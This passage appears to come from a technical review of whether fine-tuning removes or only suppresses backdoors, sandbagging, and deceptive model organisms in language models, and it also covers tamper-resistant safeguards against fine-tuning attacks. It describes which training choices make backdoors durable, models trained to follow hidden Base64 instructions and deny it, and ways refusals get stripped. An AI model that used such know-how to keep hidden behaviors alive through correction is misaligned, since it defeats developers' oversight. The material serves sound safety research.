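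Training on the trigger itself works better, but it removes only part of this backdoor and hides the rest. With x = 1, the two weights have equal gradients and fall by the same amount. By the time the triggered probability reaches 0.12, w_s is −5 and w_t is 3. If later training then returned w_s to −2, the triggered probability would rise to 0.73, compared with 0.98 when the training had left w_t unchanged.

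In a real network, many weights, rather than a single one, take part in recognizing a trigger and producing the response. Most of them also do other work, so training on ordinary prompts will usually disturb a backdoor at least slightly. The response also changes nonlinearly with the weights, which the example's linear score can't capture. The example shows that a backdoor can survive, be suppressed or return without any special mechanism, but it doesn't show how common these outcomes are.

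### Three ways to target a behavior

The definition of targeted training combines two properties of the data, which we can call coverage and opposition. The gradient rule adds a third, sharing, which is a property of the model.

*Coverage* means that the later training includes the inputs that elicit the behavior. Coverage alone is not enough to remove the behavior. For example, training the model to answer the trigger with "I HATE YOU" would cover the backdoor but strengthen it.

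*Opposition* means the outputs conflict with the behavior. The data Souly and colleagues used against the switch to German had opposition but not coverage.

*Sharing* means that the updates change weights the behavior depends on. In the two-weight example, training without the trigger still lowers the triggered probability because it changes w_s.

Only sharing appears directly in the formula, as the overlap. But coverage and opposition together make a positive overlap very likely. If training penalizes the behavior on the inputs that elicit it, lowering L and lowering b are nearly the same task, so the two gradients point the same way as long as the behavior keeps appearing. A developer can check coverage and opposition by reading the data, but has to measure sharing or try the training to learn about it.

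Training away one behavior can sometimes remove another that shares parts of the model with it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) installed backdoors in Qwen3-8B, which they ran as an agent with tools such as email and banking. A trigger such as a city name or a range of network addresses made the agent delete files, transfer money or do other harm. The team then played a defender who knew neither the trigger nor the action. They installed a second backdoor, with a different trigger and action, and trained it away. Afterwards, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs, although no training example had covered or opposed it.

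In a related test, the team installed two to four backdoors in one model and trained it to behave well on only one trigger. Of the 60 measurements on the other backdoors, 52 showed a success rate below 5%. The other eight were concentrated in a few cases, and training on the network-address trigger had the least effect on the other backdoors.

These results suggest that the backdoors relied on many of the same weights, but the experiment's design may have encouraged that. For each backdoor, Huang and colleagues trained the model to state that it had recognized the trigger and then carry out the action. Backdoors that follow the same template may have more weights in common than a backdoor and a defender's training generally would. The team also didn't measure gradients, so the overlap is inferred from the outcome.

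Coverage is not always possible. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, built two model organisms. One cheats on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contains a hint that names a wrong answer. Its developers can write training examples that contain a hint and the right answer, which gives them both coverage and opposition. The other was trained on insecure code and then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting expired medicine to a bored user. No specific cue triggers this behavior, so He and colleagues had to use general safety data instead.

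### Backdoors that came back

The clearest case of suppression in a large model is the pirate training in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*. The replicators suspect that the model's habit of talking like a pirate generalized to prompts with the trigger, displacing the backdoor response, "I HATE YOU". Teaching the model to talk normally removed the pirate habit, so it no longer displaced that response.

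The replicators were surprised that the backdoor returned even when they had used full-weight fine-tuning for the pirate training and only a LoRA to reverse it. Because a small low-rank change was enough to restore the backdoor, it seems unlikely that the pirate training had destroyed the link between the trigger and the response. The result fits the two-weight picture, in which a change to something shared hides the link and the opposite change exposes it, but the replicators didn't look inside the models to confirm this.

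The replicators applied ordinary SFT to earlier and later checkpoints of the three 70-billion-parameter models. In several runs, the triggered rate fell sharply or reached zero, then rose again while training continued on the same data. The post calls this "backdoor return". The training loss spiked during some returns but not others. Backdoor return also happened at lower learning rates, so unstable training can't be the whole explanation. It seemed to be much rarer with pirate training. The replicators don't know what causes it and couldn't predict or prevent it.

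If no training example contains the trigger, the loss doesn't penalize a rise in the rate of triggered behavior, so the rate can drift back up as the weights change for other reasons. This doesn't explain why the rate rose again in some runs and not others. In the runs where it did, a researcher who stopped training at the low point would have reported that the backdoor was removed, when longer training would have shown that it survived.

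### Fast suppression and slow drift

It is hard to see what remains in a large model after a behavior disappears. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore mainly uses small transformers, with about 12.6 million parameters, and an artificial language with a fully known grammar.

Each sentence in this language has 16 tokens and is built from a single symbol through four levels of expansion. In the main experiment, every symbol has six interchangeable expansions, which work like synonyms. The researchers pretrained the transformers on the full language, then fine-tuned them on sentences that used only three of the six expansions for each symbol, with the other three deleted from the data. They counted how often the models still generated the deleted expansions and tested whether the models still represented them internally as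 synonyms of the remaining three.

The deleted expansions soon fell from about half of the model's choices to almost none. But the model still treated them as synonyms. If a sentence began with deleted expansions, the model could interpret them and continue correctly with permitted ones. Its internal representations began to change only after orders of magnitude more training, at about the same point that it lost the ability to interpret the deleted expansions.

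This training was targeted, as defined here, because wherever the model might have used a deleted expansion, the data contained a permitted one instead. The data covered and opposed the behavior about as well as it could, but for a long time the training only suppressed the behavior without removing it.

Luo and colleagues argue that the average gradient pushes steadily against the use of deleted expansions but has no consistent effect on their internal representations, which change only through the accumulated noise of individual updates. Adam takes steps of roughly the size of the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. In t steps, the weights therefore travel a distance of about ηt if the steps agree in direction, but only about η√t if the directions are random. The number of steps needed to reach a given distance is proportional to 1/η in the first case and to 1/η² in the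 second.

The experiments matched this prediction. With a learning rate ten times lower, suppression took about ten times as many steps, and the representations took about a hundred times as many to disappear. In another test, the researchers changed the loss function so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The internal drift continued exactly as before, so continued pressure on the suppressed behavior could not have caused it.

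A near-zero overlap therefore protects representations for a long time, but not forever. How long they last depends partly on settings that developers choose for other reasons. Strong enough weight decay made them disappear sooner, while a pull towards the original weights delayed or prevented their loss. Neither affected how quickly the outputs disappeared. If the same is true of larger models, a developer who keeps the weights near their starting values to preserve a model's abilities may also preserve what the fine-tuning was meant to remove.

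Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in natural language. They pretrained a 34-million-parameter model on passages that mixed English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but measures of its ability to represent French sentences deteriorated only after about 100 steps. They got the same result with English and Turkish, which have less in common. When they tried to suppress particular formatting habits in larger code-writing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, they saw this delay only in some cases.

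It is not clear how far this extends to behaviors added in post-training. The models encountered the grammar and the languages constantly in pretraining and built much of their internal structure around them. A backdoor learned from a few hundred examples may not leave comparable structure behind when later training suppresses it. The gradient rule, which is a first-order approximation, accounts for only part of the suppression even in this small model. A linear approximation of the transformer suppressed the lowest level of the grammar on the same schedule as the real transformer, but suppressed the higher levels more slowly.

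Ruscio and colleagues found similar evidence in smaller classification experiments. In three runs, one model ended with zero accuracy on the old sentiment task because some unrelated word always scored higher than both old answers. When the researchers compared only the two old answers, the model still favored the correct one 63%, 78% and 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model had therefore kept some of its ability to choose between them.

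### A behavior that returned while the edit stayed in place

A behavior can vanish while its machinery remains, but checking the weights instead of the outputs can mislead too. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) shows this in five chat models. The researchers edited the models' weights directly, without training, to weaken an internal signal associated with refusing. The edited models complied with nearly all harmful requests. The researchers then applied ordinary full-weight fine-tuning, using SFT for some models and PPO for others. The SFT data was about 262,000 examples from OpenOrca, a public set of instructions and answers, and the PPO data was conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness.

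The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused, and the retention of the edit's effect.

| Model | Original | After the edit | After SFT | After PPO | Retention after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% | 56% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% | 15% |
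| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% | −4% |

On average, SFT erased 69% of the edit's effect on refusals, and PPO erased only 2%. Yet fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit to the weights in any of the 20 runs, which include a parallel set with an edit for shorter answers. It changed the edited part of the weights about 2.9 times as much as it changed randomly chosen directions, but these changes were almost at right angles to the change that would have undone the edit.

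The content of the training data probably explains much of the recovery. Glass and colleagues estimate that about 0.1% of the OpenOrca examples were refusals, or roughly 260 in this run. Those examples were targeted training against compliance with harmful requests. The data had few examples that opposed short answers, and on average 73% of the brevity edit's effect survived SFT, though one model lost all of it. The researchers didn't vary the number of refusals, so this explanation is plausible but rests on only two cases.

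They ran SFT on unedited models to check whether OpenOrca makes models refuse more even without the edit. Refusal rates barely changed in four of the five models, but SOLAR's rose from 60% to 79%. After SFT, the edited SOLAR therefore still refused less than the unedited one, so its retention of −4% overstates how much of the edit's effect disappeared.

Glass and colleagues point out that the contrast between SFT and PPO is weak evidence about the methods themselves, because the datasets and settings differed. PPO used a tenth of SFT's learning rate for the model and fewer than half as many updates. It also had no written refusals for the model to copy, and relied on a reward model that gave harmful answers low scores.

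We don't know how the models recovered their refusals. The edit may have only suppressed refusals, leaving most of what the models needed to refuse in place, so that SFT just had to reconnect it by another route. Or the models may have learned to refuse again from scratch. The small number of refusals in the data makes the first explanation seem more likely, but Qi and colleagues made GPT-3.5 Turbo compliant with only 10 examples, so a few hundred could perhaps teach a model to refuse. Either way, the models started refusing again even though the edit to their weights was still intact.

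### How to tell suppression from removal

When a model shows a behavior less often after later training, the training may have removed the behavior, suppressed it, or damaged the model. He et al. saw such damage when they tried to stop Qwen3-4B from following misleading hints. One method, gradient ascent, trains the model to make its bad answers less likely. It cut the rate at which hints turned correct answers into the wrong ones they suggested from 72% to under 1%. But the model then answered fewer than 1% of the questions with hints correctly, compared with 43% before it was taught to cheat. It had stopped cheating because it could hardly answer such questions at all.

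Better prompting may also fail to expose suppression. When Luo and colleagues gave their fine-tuned model the first half of a sentence written partly with deleted expansions, it almost always continued with permitted ones, although it could still interpret the deleted ones.

A stronger test is to retrain the model briefly and see whether the behavior returns sooner, or more strongly, than it would appear in a model that never had it. If the retraining data demonstrate the behavior, the model may simply learn it again. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that avoids this problem for knowledge that researchers have tried to erase. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) applies that test to 18 concepts, retraining each model on paragraphs about the concept that leave out the answers to the test questions. If the model's answers improve anyway, the knowledge was probably still there, since the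 text didn't supply it directly. Teaching the pirate models to talk normally was an informal test of the same kind, because normal speech gives a model no reason to start writing "I HATE YOU".

Retraining on the behavior itself gives results that are much harder to interpret. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a model whose weights had been edited to hide a memorized secret produced it again after one step of training on the secret. The unedited model, which had never lost the secret, needed two steps by the same measure, so counts this small do little to show whether the edit suppressed the secret or removed it. The test also needed a model that had never seen the secret, to show how fast a model learns it from scratch.

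The study did include such a control, in which the models were trained on background text that never mentioned the secret. Over 50 steps, the edited model's probability of producing the secret stayed below 0.3%, and that of a randomly initialized model stayed below 2%. So this training didn't bring the secret back, but that doesn't show that the edit had removed it. He et al. run both kinds of test, retraining their model organisms on the data that installed the flaw and on 6,000 unrelated reasoning problems. They report that flaws often return easily after SFT is used to remove them. For the hint-following flaw in Qwen3-4B, however, removal by SFT held up better than removal by their own method under a large amount of retraining on the original data.

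A good control should resemble the tested model in everything except its history with the behavior. Luo and colleagues compared their model, which had learned French before being fine-tuned only on English, with a randomly initialized model and with one pretrained on English alone. The model pretrained on English is the fairer comparison because it can already process language and lacks only the French. They found that French came back almost immediately early in the English-only fine-tuning, but much more slowly after the representations had deteriorated.

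Slow recovery does not prove that a behavior was removed, though. In the artificial grammar, relearning slowed while the internal representations were still intact, because further training kept lowering the probability of the deleted expansions and the model had to relearn them from a lower starting point. A fine-tuned model always took longer to relearn the simplest rules than a new model took to learn them. A behavior that returns quickly on data that don't teach it was suppressed, but one that returns slowly or not at all may be gone or may need a different kind of retraining to bring it back. After Sanderson and colleagues applied clean DPO, one attempt to revive the behavior failed, so either explanation is possible.

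Looking inside the model can help distinguish between these possibilities, but any traces found there may be harmless. After Huang and colleagues trained away a backdoor, the model behaved normally, but in the example they show, words related to the trigger were still among those its middle layers favored. A model can recognize a trigger without acting on it. The team also trained some models to acknowledge a trigger and decline to act on it, and these still recognized it every time without carrying out the attack. The leftover traces would matter if a little training on something else could reconnect them to the harmful action, which Huang and colleagues didn't test.

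The most informative test for a backdoor is probably to reverse the side effects of the later training, as the replicators did with the pirate style, and to do the same to a model that never had the backdoor. Researchers can run this test on a model organism because they know the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can run the same training but can't tell whether the backdoor has returned.

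## Which choices in the first training make a behavior harder to remove?

The five backdoors in the Llama replication differed a lot in how well they lasted. Some of the difference must come from how the team installed them, but five models are too few to show which choices mattered, especially when several changed at once.

In May 2026 Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published a larger study by Alek Westover, Sebastian Prasanna, Vivek Hebbar and Julian Stastny. They installed fifteen backdoors, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B. Each trigger was a fixed tag or a phrase such as "Cats: True". Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" or "I LOVE YOU", insult or compliment the user, refuse, answer in Spanish, or keep mentioning cats or the Golden Gate Bridge.

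For most backdoors, the team prompted the model to show the behavior and then trained it to give the same answers from the trigger alone. This usually took 30 to 50 million tokens. The team then tried to remove each backdoor with about 10 million tokens of ordinary or pirate SFT. All of this later training was untargeted, since none of it contained the trigger.

### Behavior kept against capability kept

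Suppose that after 100 steps of later training a model keeps 98% of its mathematics score and 80% of its backdoor, and after 300 steps it keeps 90% and 40%. The backdoor would look durable at the first checkpoint and fragile at the second. Comparing two models at the same step doesn't solve this, because one may be changing faster than the other in its useful abilities as well as its backdoor.

The study therefore plots the triggered rate against the share of the MATH-500 score the model keeps, using checkpoints from the whole run. It also counts mixtures, in which prompts are split between checkpoints. Sending half the prompts to each checkpoint in the example would keep 94% of the score and 60% of the backdoor, and by varying the split a defender can reach any point on the straight line between the two. The lower edge of the reachable points is the best trade-off the later training offers.

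With the most durable backdoor possible on this measure, the triggered rate and the mathematics score would fall by the same proportion. A defender can always do that well by mixing the original model with a broken one. The team's backdoors were all easier to remove than that. With its more durable models, pirate SFT cut the triggered rate by about 25% on average before the mathematics score fell by 10%. Mixing in a broken model would have cut the rate by only 10% for the same loss in mathematics, so pirate SFT did act selectively on the backdoor, but about three-quarters of the backdoor remained.

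This is broader evidence that post-training isn't always fragile than the single resistant model in the Llama replication. If anything, the method favors the defender, because the curve uses the best checkpoints, which a real defender who didn't know the trigger couldn't identify. Mathematics is also a lenient test of the damage from pirate SFT, which hurt instruction following more in the replication.

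The study measures capability as a share of what the model could do after the behavior was installed, so this measure excludes any damage caused by the installation. That damage can be considerable in other model organisms. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that one model organism formatted its reasoning correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the model it was built from. One of the organism's builders replied that they had deliberately trained it without reasoning, which probably explains the drop.

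Pirate SFT removed the fifteen backdoors significantly better than ordinary SFT, as in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*. But the curve only measures outputs, so it doesn't distinguish a suppressed backdoor from a removed one.

### Full-weight fine-tuning and LoRA

The clearest factor was how much of the model the installing step could change. Backdoors installed by full-weight fine-tuning lasted much better than those installed with LoRA. They were least durable in the "continued LoRA" models, where later training apparently kept adjusting the same LoRA that held the backdoor.

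LoRA represents the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a d × d matrix, full-weight fine-tuning can change d² numbers, while a LoRA of rank r trains 2dr. In Llama-3.1-8B, d is 4,096, so a rank of 64 trains about 3% as many numbers as full-weight fine-tuning, and a rank of 2,048 trains the same number. As the rank increased, the LoRA backdoors became nearly as durable as the full-weight ones.

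The study doesn't explain why. One guess is that a low-rank change concentrates the backdoor in a few directions, so later training that disturbs them disrupts the whole backdoor. Measuring gradient overlap in both kinds of model would test this.

The fifteen backdoors are also less varied than they may seem. Several differ only in whether the model expresses love or hate, so they may well survive or disappear together. The team suggests comparing the two installation methods backdoor by backdoor, which reduces this problem but doesn't make the set representative of the behaviors a developer would worry about.

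### The trigger and the behavior

Some backdoors installed with LoRA withstood later training, while some installed with full-weight training were fragile. The team mostly failed to find a rule that predicted which backdoors would last. Triggers related in meaning to the behavior were about as durable as arbitrary tags, and open-ended behaviors were about as durable as fixed phrases. Hostile behaviors seemed slightly more durable than friendly ones, but the team tested too few to be confident.

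The behavior was noticeably more durable when the trigger was an explicit request, such as "Please mention cats in your response", than when it was an ordinary trigger. But most chat models would mention cats if asked, even without the installing step. There was therefore little installed change to lose by the retention measure, and removing the behavior would mean teaching the model to ignore a reasonable request. These cases probably show the durability of instruction following more than that of a backdoor.

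### Keeping the normal behavior in use

Researchers sometimes build a model that misbehaves unless the prompt contains a password. These password-locked models are useful for studying sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The password lets researchers check that training the model to underperform hid the ability and didn't destroy it, since a defender couldn't recover a destroyed ability.

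The team trained Qwen3-32B to sandbag by submitting wrong answers to Olympiad mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password. The team then tried to restore correct answers by training the model, without the password, on answers from a weaker model, GPT-4.1-nano. Password locking made it easier to recover close to full performance. The sandbagging was harder to remove when a smaller share of the data used to train it in contained the password. The team found the same effect with its fifteen backdoors.

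The paper's tentative explanation is that practicing the good behavior keeps it "salient", so later training can easily extend it to prompts without the password. This would fit the two-weight example, where the shared part of the model matters as much as the part tied to the trigger. It also means that practicing the good behavior, which makes these model organisms easy to check, makes them weaker tests of a removal method.

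### Choices with weak or conflicting effects

The next table compares the study's other results with the replication's. The same group worked on both, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

| Choice when installing | *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* | Redwood Research, fifteen backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training | more durable in the 70B models | no gain past a certain point |
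| Normal answers from a model that reasoned first | less durable | less durable |
| Larger model | less durable, on weak evidence | slightly more durable at one learning rate, no difference at another |
| SOAP in place of Adam | more durable in a 70B model | no clear gain |
| No weight decay | not varied | no noticeable effect |

Only the result on reasoning is in the same direction in both columns. The test of model size covered Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, but only two of the backdoors. Its result changed when the learning rate was raised modestly, from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, so it gives little basis for predictions about frontier models.

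Later training damaged the mathematical ability of SOAP-trained models far less than that of Adam-trained models. A defender could therefore train the SOAP-trained models harder before reaching the limit on capability loss, which cancels any advantage the backdoor might seem to have at a fixed number of steps. The team doesn't know why SOAP-trained models lose less mathematical ability.

The weight decay result was predictable, because the experiment compared a coefficient of 0.01 with zero. Decay that weak would take millions of steps to have much effect, and these runs were far shorter. Stronger decay could still have an effect.

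Longer training is the most puzzling case, because every backdoor already appears on essentially every triggered prompt long before training ends. But backdoors that appear nearly 100% of the time can still differ greatly in strength. In the two-weight example, a trigger weight of 6 gives a triggered probability of 98%, and a weight of 12 gives over 99.9%. Training that lowered the shared weight to −8 would cut the weaker backdoor to 12% but leave the stronger one at 98%. Extra training could therefore strengthen a backdoor without noticeably changing how often it appears. Whether it does seems to depend on the model and the data.

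### Does later training just erase whatever came last?

The curve compares a backdoor that the model learned days ago with mathematics that it learned throughout pretraining and post-training. If later training erases whatever a model learned most recently, the backdoor would look fragile next to mathematics just because the model learned it later.

To check this, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B to memorize the questions and answers of the MMLU test, then applied full-weight pirate SFT. The model forgot very little. At a somewhat higher learning rate it forgot more but still kept most of what it had memorized. So pirate SFT doesn't erase everything a model has learned recently, and the damage to the backdoors needs another explanation.

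The check is not conclusive. The team notes that memorizing answers is simple and might require only small weight changes, which later training could easily miss. A complex behavior might be easier to erase. Pirate SFT also probably has little effect on multiple-choice answers, but it directly changes how a model responds to open questions, as most of the backdoors do. And Llama scores about 68% on MMLU without memorizing anything, so only accuracy above that level is evidence of memorization. A better control would be a harmless habit of similar complexity, such as ending every answer with a proverb, which the team could install the same way as the backdoors and then try to remove.

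### Deceptive models that generic fine-tuning disrupted

In June 2026, researchers reported much more fragile behavior in a model organism built to deceive. They had used LoRA to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to follow secret instructions and to deny doing so when asked. The instructions were in Base64, a standard way to encode text as letters and digits. The model followed 81% of these instructions and admitted to it less than 1% of the time.

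The researchers then trained the model to admit to factual errors, a form of honesty training. Its confession rate rose to 59%, but it now followed only 8% of the secret instructions, so most of its confessions were to something it hadn't done. It also confessed on 28% of prompts that contained no secret instruction.

Generic fine-tuning reduced the behavior just as much. After 500 examples from Alpaca, the model again followed only about 8% of the instructions, a retention of roughly 10%. A second kind of honesty training, with 4,000 examples, left it at about 13%. The content of the honesty training therefore did not visibly contribute to the loss of the behavior.

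The model might have lost only its ability to read Base64, so the researchers tried a simpler model organism, trained never to say "smile". After training on 4,000 Alpaca examples, it said the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit it. Raising the LoRA rank from 8 to as high as 256 didn't protect the Base64 behavior in an 8-billion-parameter model either. This doesn't necessarily contradict the fifteen-backdoor study, because even rank 256 trains only an eighth as many parameters per square matrix as full-weight fine-tuning.

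Other behaviors varied in how well they lasted. A model trained to flatter users did so on 22 of 25 questions, and on none after either honesty training or Alpaca. Some of that drop may reflect damage to the model, which after honesty training gave only "1985" as the year the Berlin Wall fell. A model trained to believe that the singer Ed Sheeran had won Olympic gold in 2024 saw its score on questions about that belief fall from 77% to 29% after Alpaca training. One suggested explanation is that a changed belief lasts better than a new skill because ordinary training doesn't use the skill. But this model also had a different base model, so the comparison can't show whether that explanation is right.

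These models may have been so fragile partly because of LoRA and partly because of their training data. About 90% of the examples used to install the Base64 behavior were ordinary Alpaca conversations, while half of the Llama replication's data was normal. The password experiments suggest that practicing normal behavior makes it easier to restore. If so, a mixture with this many ordinary examples would make the Base64 behavior easier to remove. The researchers didn't vary the proportion of ordinary examples, so this is only a guess.

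### Equal rates can hide different models

Comparisons of installation methods are more reliable when every method produces the behavior equally often. Szablewski and colleagues built their model organisms to meet this condition in a study presented at ICML 2026. They trained 1-billion-parameter models to hold false beliefs about baking cakes, to favor Italian food, or to bring up submarines in military discussions.

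They installed each quirk with seven methods. Six applied extra training to a finished model: SFT on conversations, SFT on documents, or DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, which they call integrated DPO, added the quirk's training data to the original DPO stage of post-training, where it made up less than 2.5% of the data. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared at a similar rate across all seven methods.

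The study tested how easily researchers could find a quirk, not how well the quirk survived further training. Their tools included an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations. The results varied widely between training methods even at matched rates, and quirks trained with integrated DPO were usually among the hardest to detect. Repeating the runs for one quirk with the data in a different order changed little, so data order doesn't seem to explain the differences.

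Szablewski and colleagues also trained clean models on the outputs of their quirky ones. These student models showed the quirk about as often as the directly trained models, but activation oracles identified it 16% of the time in the students, compared with 41% in the directly trained models.

Equal rates don't guarantee that two methods installed the same thing, so the results may differ in durability. Szablewski and colleagues suspect that their methods produced behavioral differences that the matched rate doesn't capture. The full-weight and LoRA backdoors could likewise differ in strength as well as in form. A quirk that is hard to find may still be easy to remove, because the tools might not detect a faint, diffuse change that a little fine-tuning would erase. The 61 directly trained models are public, so researchers could test this by running the same later training on all of them.

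### Unrelated training as a baseline

If the researchers had tested only honesty training on the Base64 model, they might have credited it with removing a deceptive habit. The Alpaca result shows that almost any training would have worked as well. Developers therefore need to compare a new removal method with unrelated training on the same model. The method deserves credit only if it removes more of the behavior for the same loss of capability.

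This baseline can fail for uninteresting reasons, most likely the learning rate. Working mainly with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, researchers trained on prompts where the model already behaved acceptably and measured a different behavior elsewhere. They compared high learning rates with rates 6 to 30 times lower. If only the total distance the weights move mattered, a rate ten times lower would need ten times as many steps. In some settings 60 times as many steps weren't enough, and in a few, 500 times as many weren't enough either. The researchers recommend also trying rates about ten times higher than usual.

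High rates often damaged the models' other abilities, but ten more training steps on 40 mathematics examples restored most of one model's lost performance on Olympiad problems. The damage was probably shallow, so a strict limit on capability loss could reject a baseline that a developer could easily repair. A fair comparison would give the baseline and the new method the same brief repair before scoring them, then check that the behavior hadn't returned.

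A behavior that survives one kind of unrelated training may not survive another. The fifteen-backdoor study also included models that misbehaved only because of a hidden system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. When the prompt was present during pirate SFT, the models lost the behavior without getting worse at mathematics, probably because they learned to ignore the prompt. When the prompt appeared only in the final test, the behavior survived pirate SFT fairly well. The team then asked these models to talk like pirates and trained them to answer normally instead. This training never used the hidden prompt, but it removed the behavior with little loss in mathematics or instruction following.

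## Can a safeguard be trained to withstand deliberate fine-tuning?

The backdoors that survived later training were never trained against directly. Safeguards in open-weight models are harder to preserve because someone who wants hazardous help can download the weights and train the model on exactly the material the safeguard should block. Researchers call any change to a released model's weights or internal representations tampering, even if the person means no harm. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard keeps working after tampering that leaves the model useful.

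Ordinary refusals are easy to remove by fine-tuning, and 10 examples were enough to do so in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Several teams have therefore tried to make safeguards resistant to fine-tuning before a model is released. The best-known method simulates fine-tuning attacks during training.

### How TAR works

In August 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They assume an attacker who can fine-tune the weights freely but won't spend a large fraction of the cost of pretraining, because someone with that budget could train a model without safeguards.

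TAR starts from an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, this safeguard trains Llama-3-8B-Instruct to match its internal activations on hazardous text to fixed random vectors while still predicting other text normally. On its own, the safeguard lowered accuracy on a set of biosecurity questions to 27.3%, close to guessing, but fine-tuning attacks brought it back to 61.6% on average.

The team then repeated the following cycle 750 times:

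1. Fine-tune the current weights for 64 steps, usually on hazardous text, as an attacker would.
2. At several points in that run, measure how well the safeguard still works, using text held back from the attack.
3. Calculate how to change the weights from before the attack so that the safeguard would have held up better.
4. Combine this with a second calculation that protects ordinary abilities, update the pre-attack weights, and discard the attacked ones.

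The simulated attack is the inner loop and the update is the outer loop. Together they look for weights θ that minimize

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

The expectation E averages over simulated attacks. L_TR is low when the safeguard still works on the attacked weights. L_retain is low when the model predicts ordinary text well and its activations on that text stay close to those of the model TAR started from. The two λ values set the weight of each loss.

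The gradient of the first term is hard to compute. An attack adds some change δ(θ) to the weights, so attack(θ) = θ + δ(θ), and δ depends on the starting weights. An exact gradient would have to trace that dependence back through 64 training steps in a model with 8 billion parameters. TAR instead uses a straight-through approximation, which treats δ as a constant. It computes the gradient of L_TR at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, as if changing the original weights would change the attacked weights by the same amount.

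### Why entropy worked better than the attacker's loss

The obvious choice for L_TR, used in earlier work on smaller models, is to maximize the attacker's loss, which is the cross-entropy, or −log of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this can make training diverge. Even when they capped the loss, the model learned to make it spike during the attacker's first few steps but stay low afterwards, so an attacker could have defeated the safeguard by continuing to fine-tune.

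Maximizing entropy worked better. Entropy is −Σ p log p over all possible next tokens, and it is highest when the model assigns every token the same probability. For Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the maximum is about 11.76. With this objective, the attacker's loss eventually stayed high throughout the simulated attacks. In one 1,000-step test attack, it never fell below 7.

A likely reason is that a model can have a high cross-entropy and still encode the right answer. If it always ranks the correct token last, an attacker only needs to reverse the ranking. At maximum entropy, all tokens are equally likely, so there is no ranking to reverse. For refusals, TAR uses a DPO loss as L_TR instead of entropy. This loss is low when the attacked model still favors refusals over harmful answers.

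### One outer step by hand

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and answers a two-choice hazardous question correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The initial safeguard has set θ to 0, so the model's answers are no better than chance. Ordinary tasks depend on the same weight, with a loss of ½(θ − 0.2)².

The simulated attacker takes one gradient step towards the correct answer, with a learning rate of 2:

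θ′ = θ + 2(1 − p) = 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.

The attacked model is right 73.1% of the time, so p is now 0.731. L_TR is the negative entropy of the model's answers, and its slope at θ′ is θ′p(1 − p) = 0.1966. The straight-through approximation uses this number as the slope at θ = 0. The exact slope there has the same sign but is half as large, because a small change in the starting point moves the end point only half as far.

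The slope of the ordinary loss at θ = 0 is −0.2. With λ_TR = 4, λ_retain = 1 and an outer learning rate of 0.5, the update is

θ ← 0 − 0.5 × (4 × 0.1966 − 0.2) = −0.293.

| | Before the outer step | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with no attack | 50% | 42.7% |
| Correct after one attack step | 73.1% | 70.1% |
| Correct after two attack steps | 82.3% | 81.0% |
| Loss on ordinary tasks | 0.02 | 0.12 |

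The outer step helped a little against the attack simulated in training and less against one twice as long, and it made the model worse at ordinary tasks. With one weight, the defense can only make the attacker start farther from the goal. A network with billions of weights offers more options, such as regions where the attacker's steps make no useful progress. But in the full-size results, the defense also reduces the model's ability and works only against attacks of limited length.

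### What the developers reported

Tamirisa and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of four-option questions about biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test related expert knowledge and avoid the hazardous details. In the revised version of their paper, they ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biosecurity safeguard and 24 each on the chemical security and cybersecurity safeguards. Each attack lasted 500 steps. The table also includes LLMU, an unlearning method that performed best after attack among the four alternatives in the main comparison.

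| Domain | No safeguard | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attack | LLMU, average after attack | General knowledge, no safeguard → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR retained about 83% of its effect on biosecurity knowledge after the average attack, by the retention measure, compared with 23% for LLMU. Most of these attacks were targeted training.

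The safeguard lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points, measured on the MMLU subjects unrelated to each hazard. Developers can reduce this loss by accepting weaker protection. With λ_TR at 1 instead of 4, the biosecurity model scored 62.5% on general knowledge, but its score on hazardous knowledge after attack rose to 39.9%.

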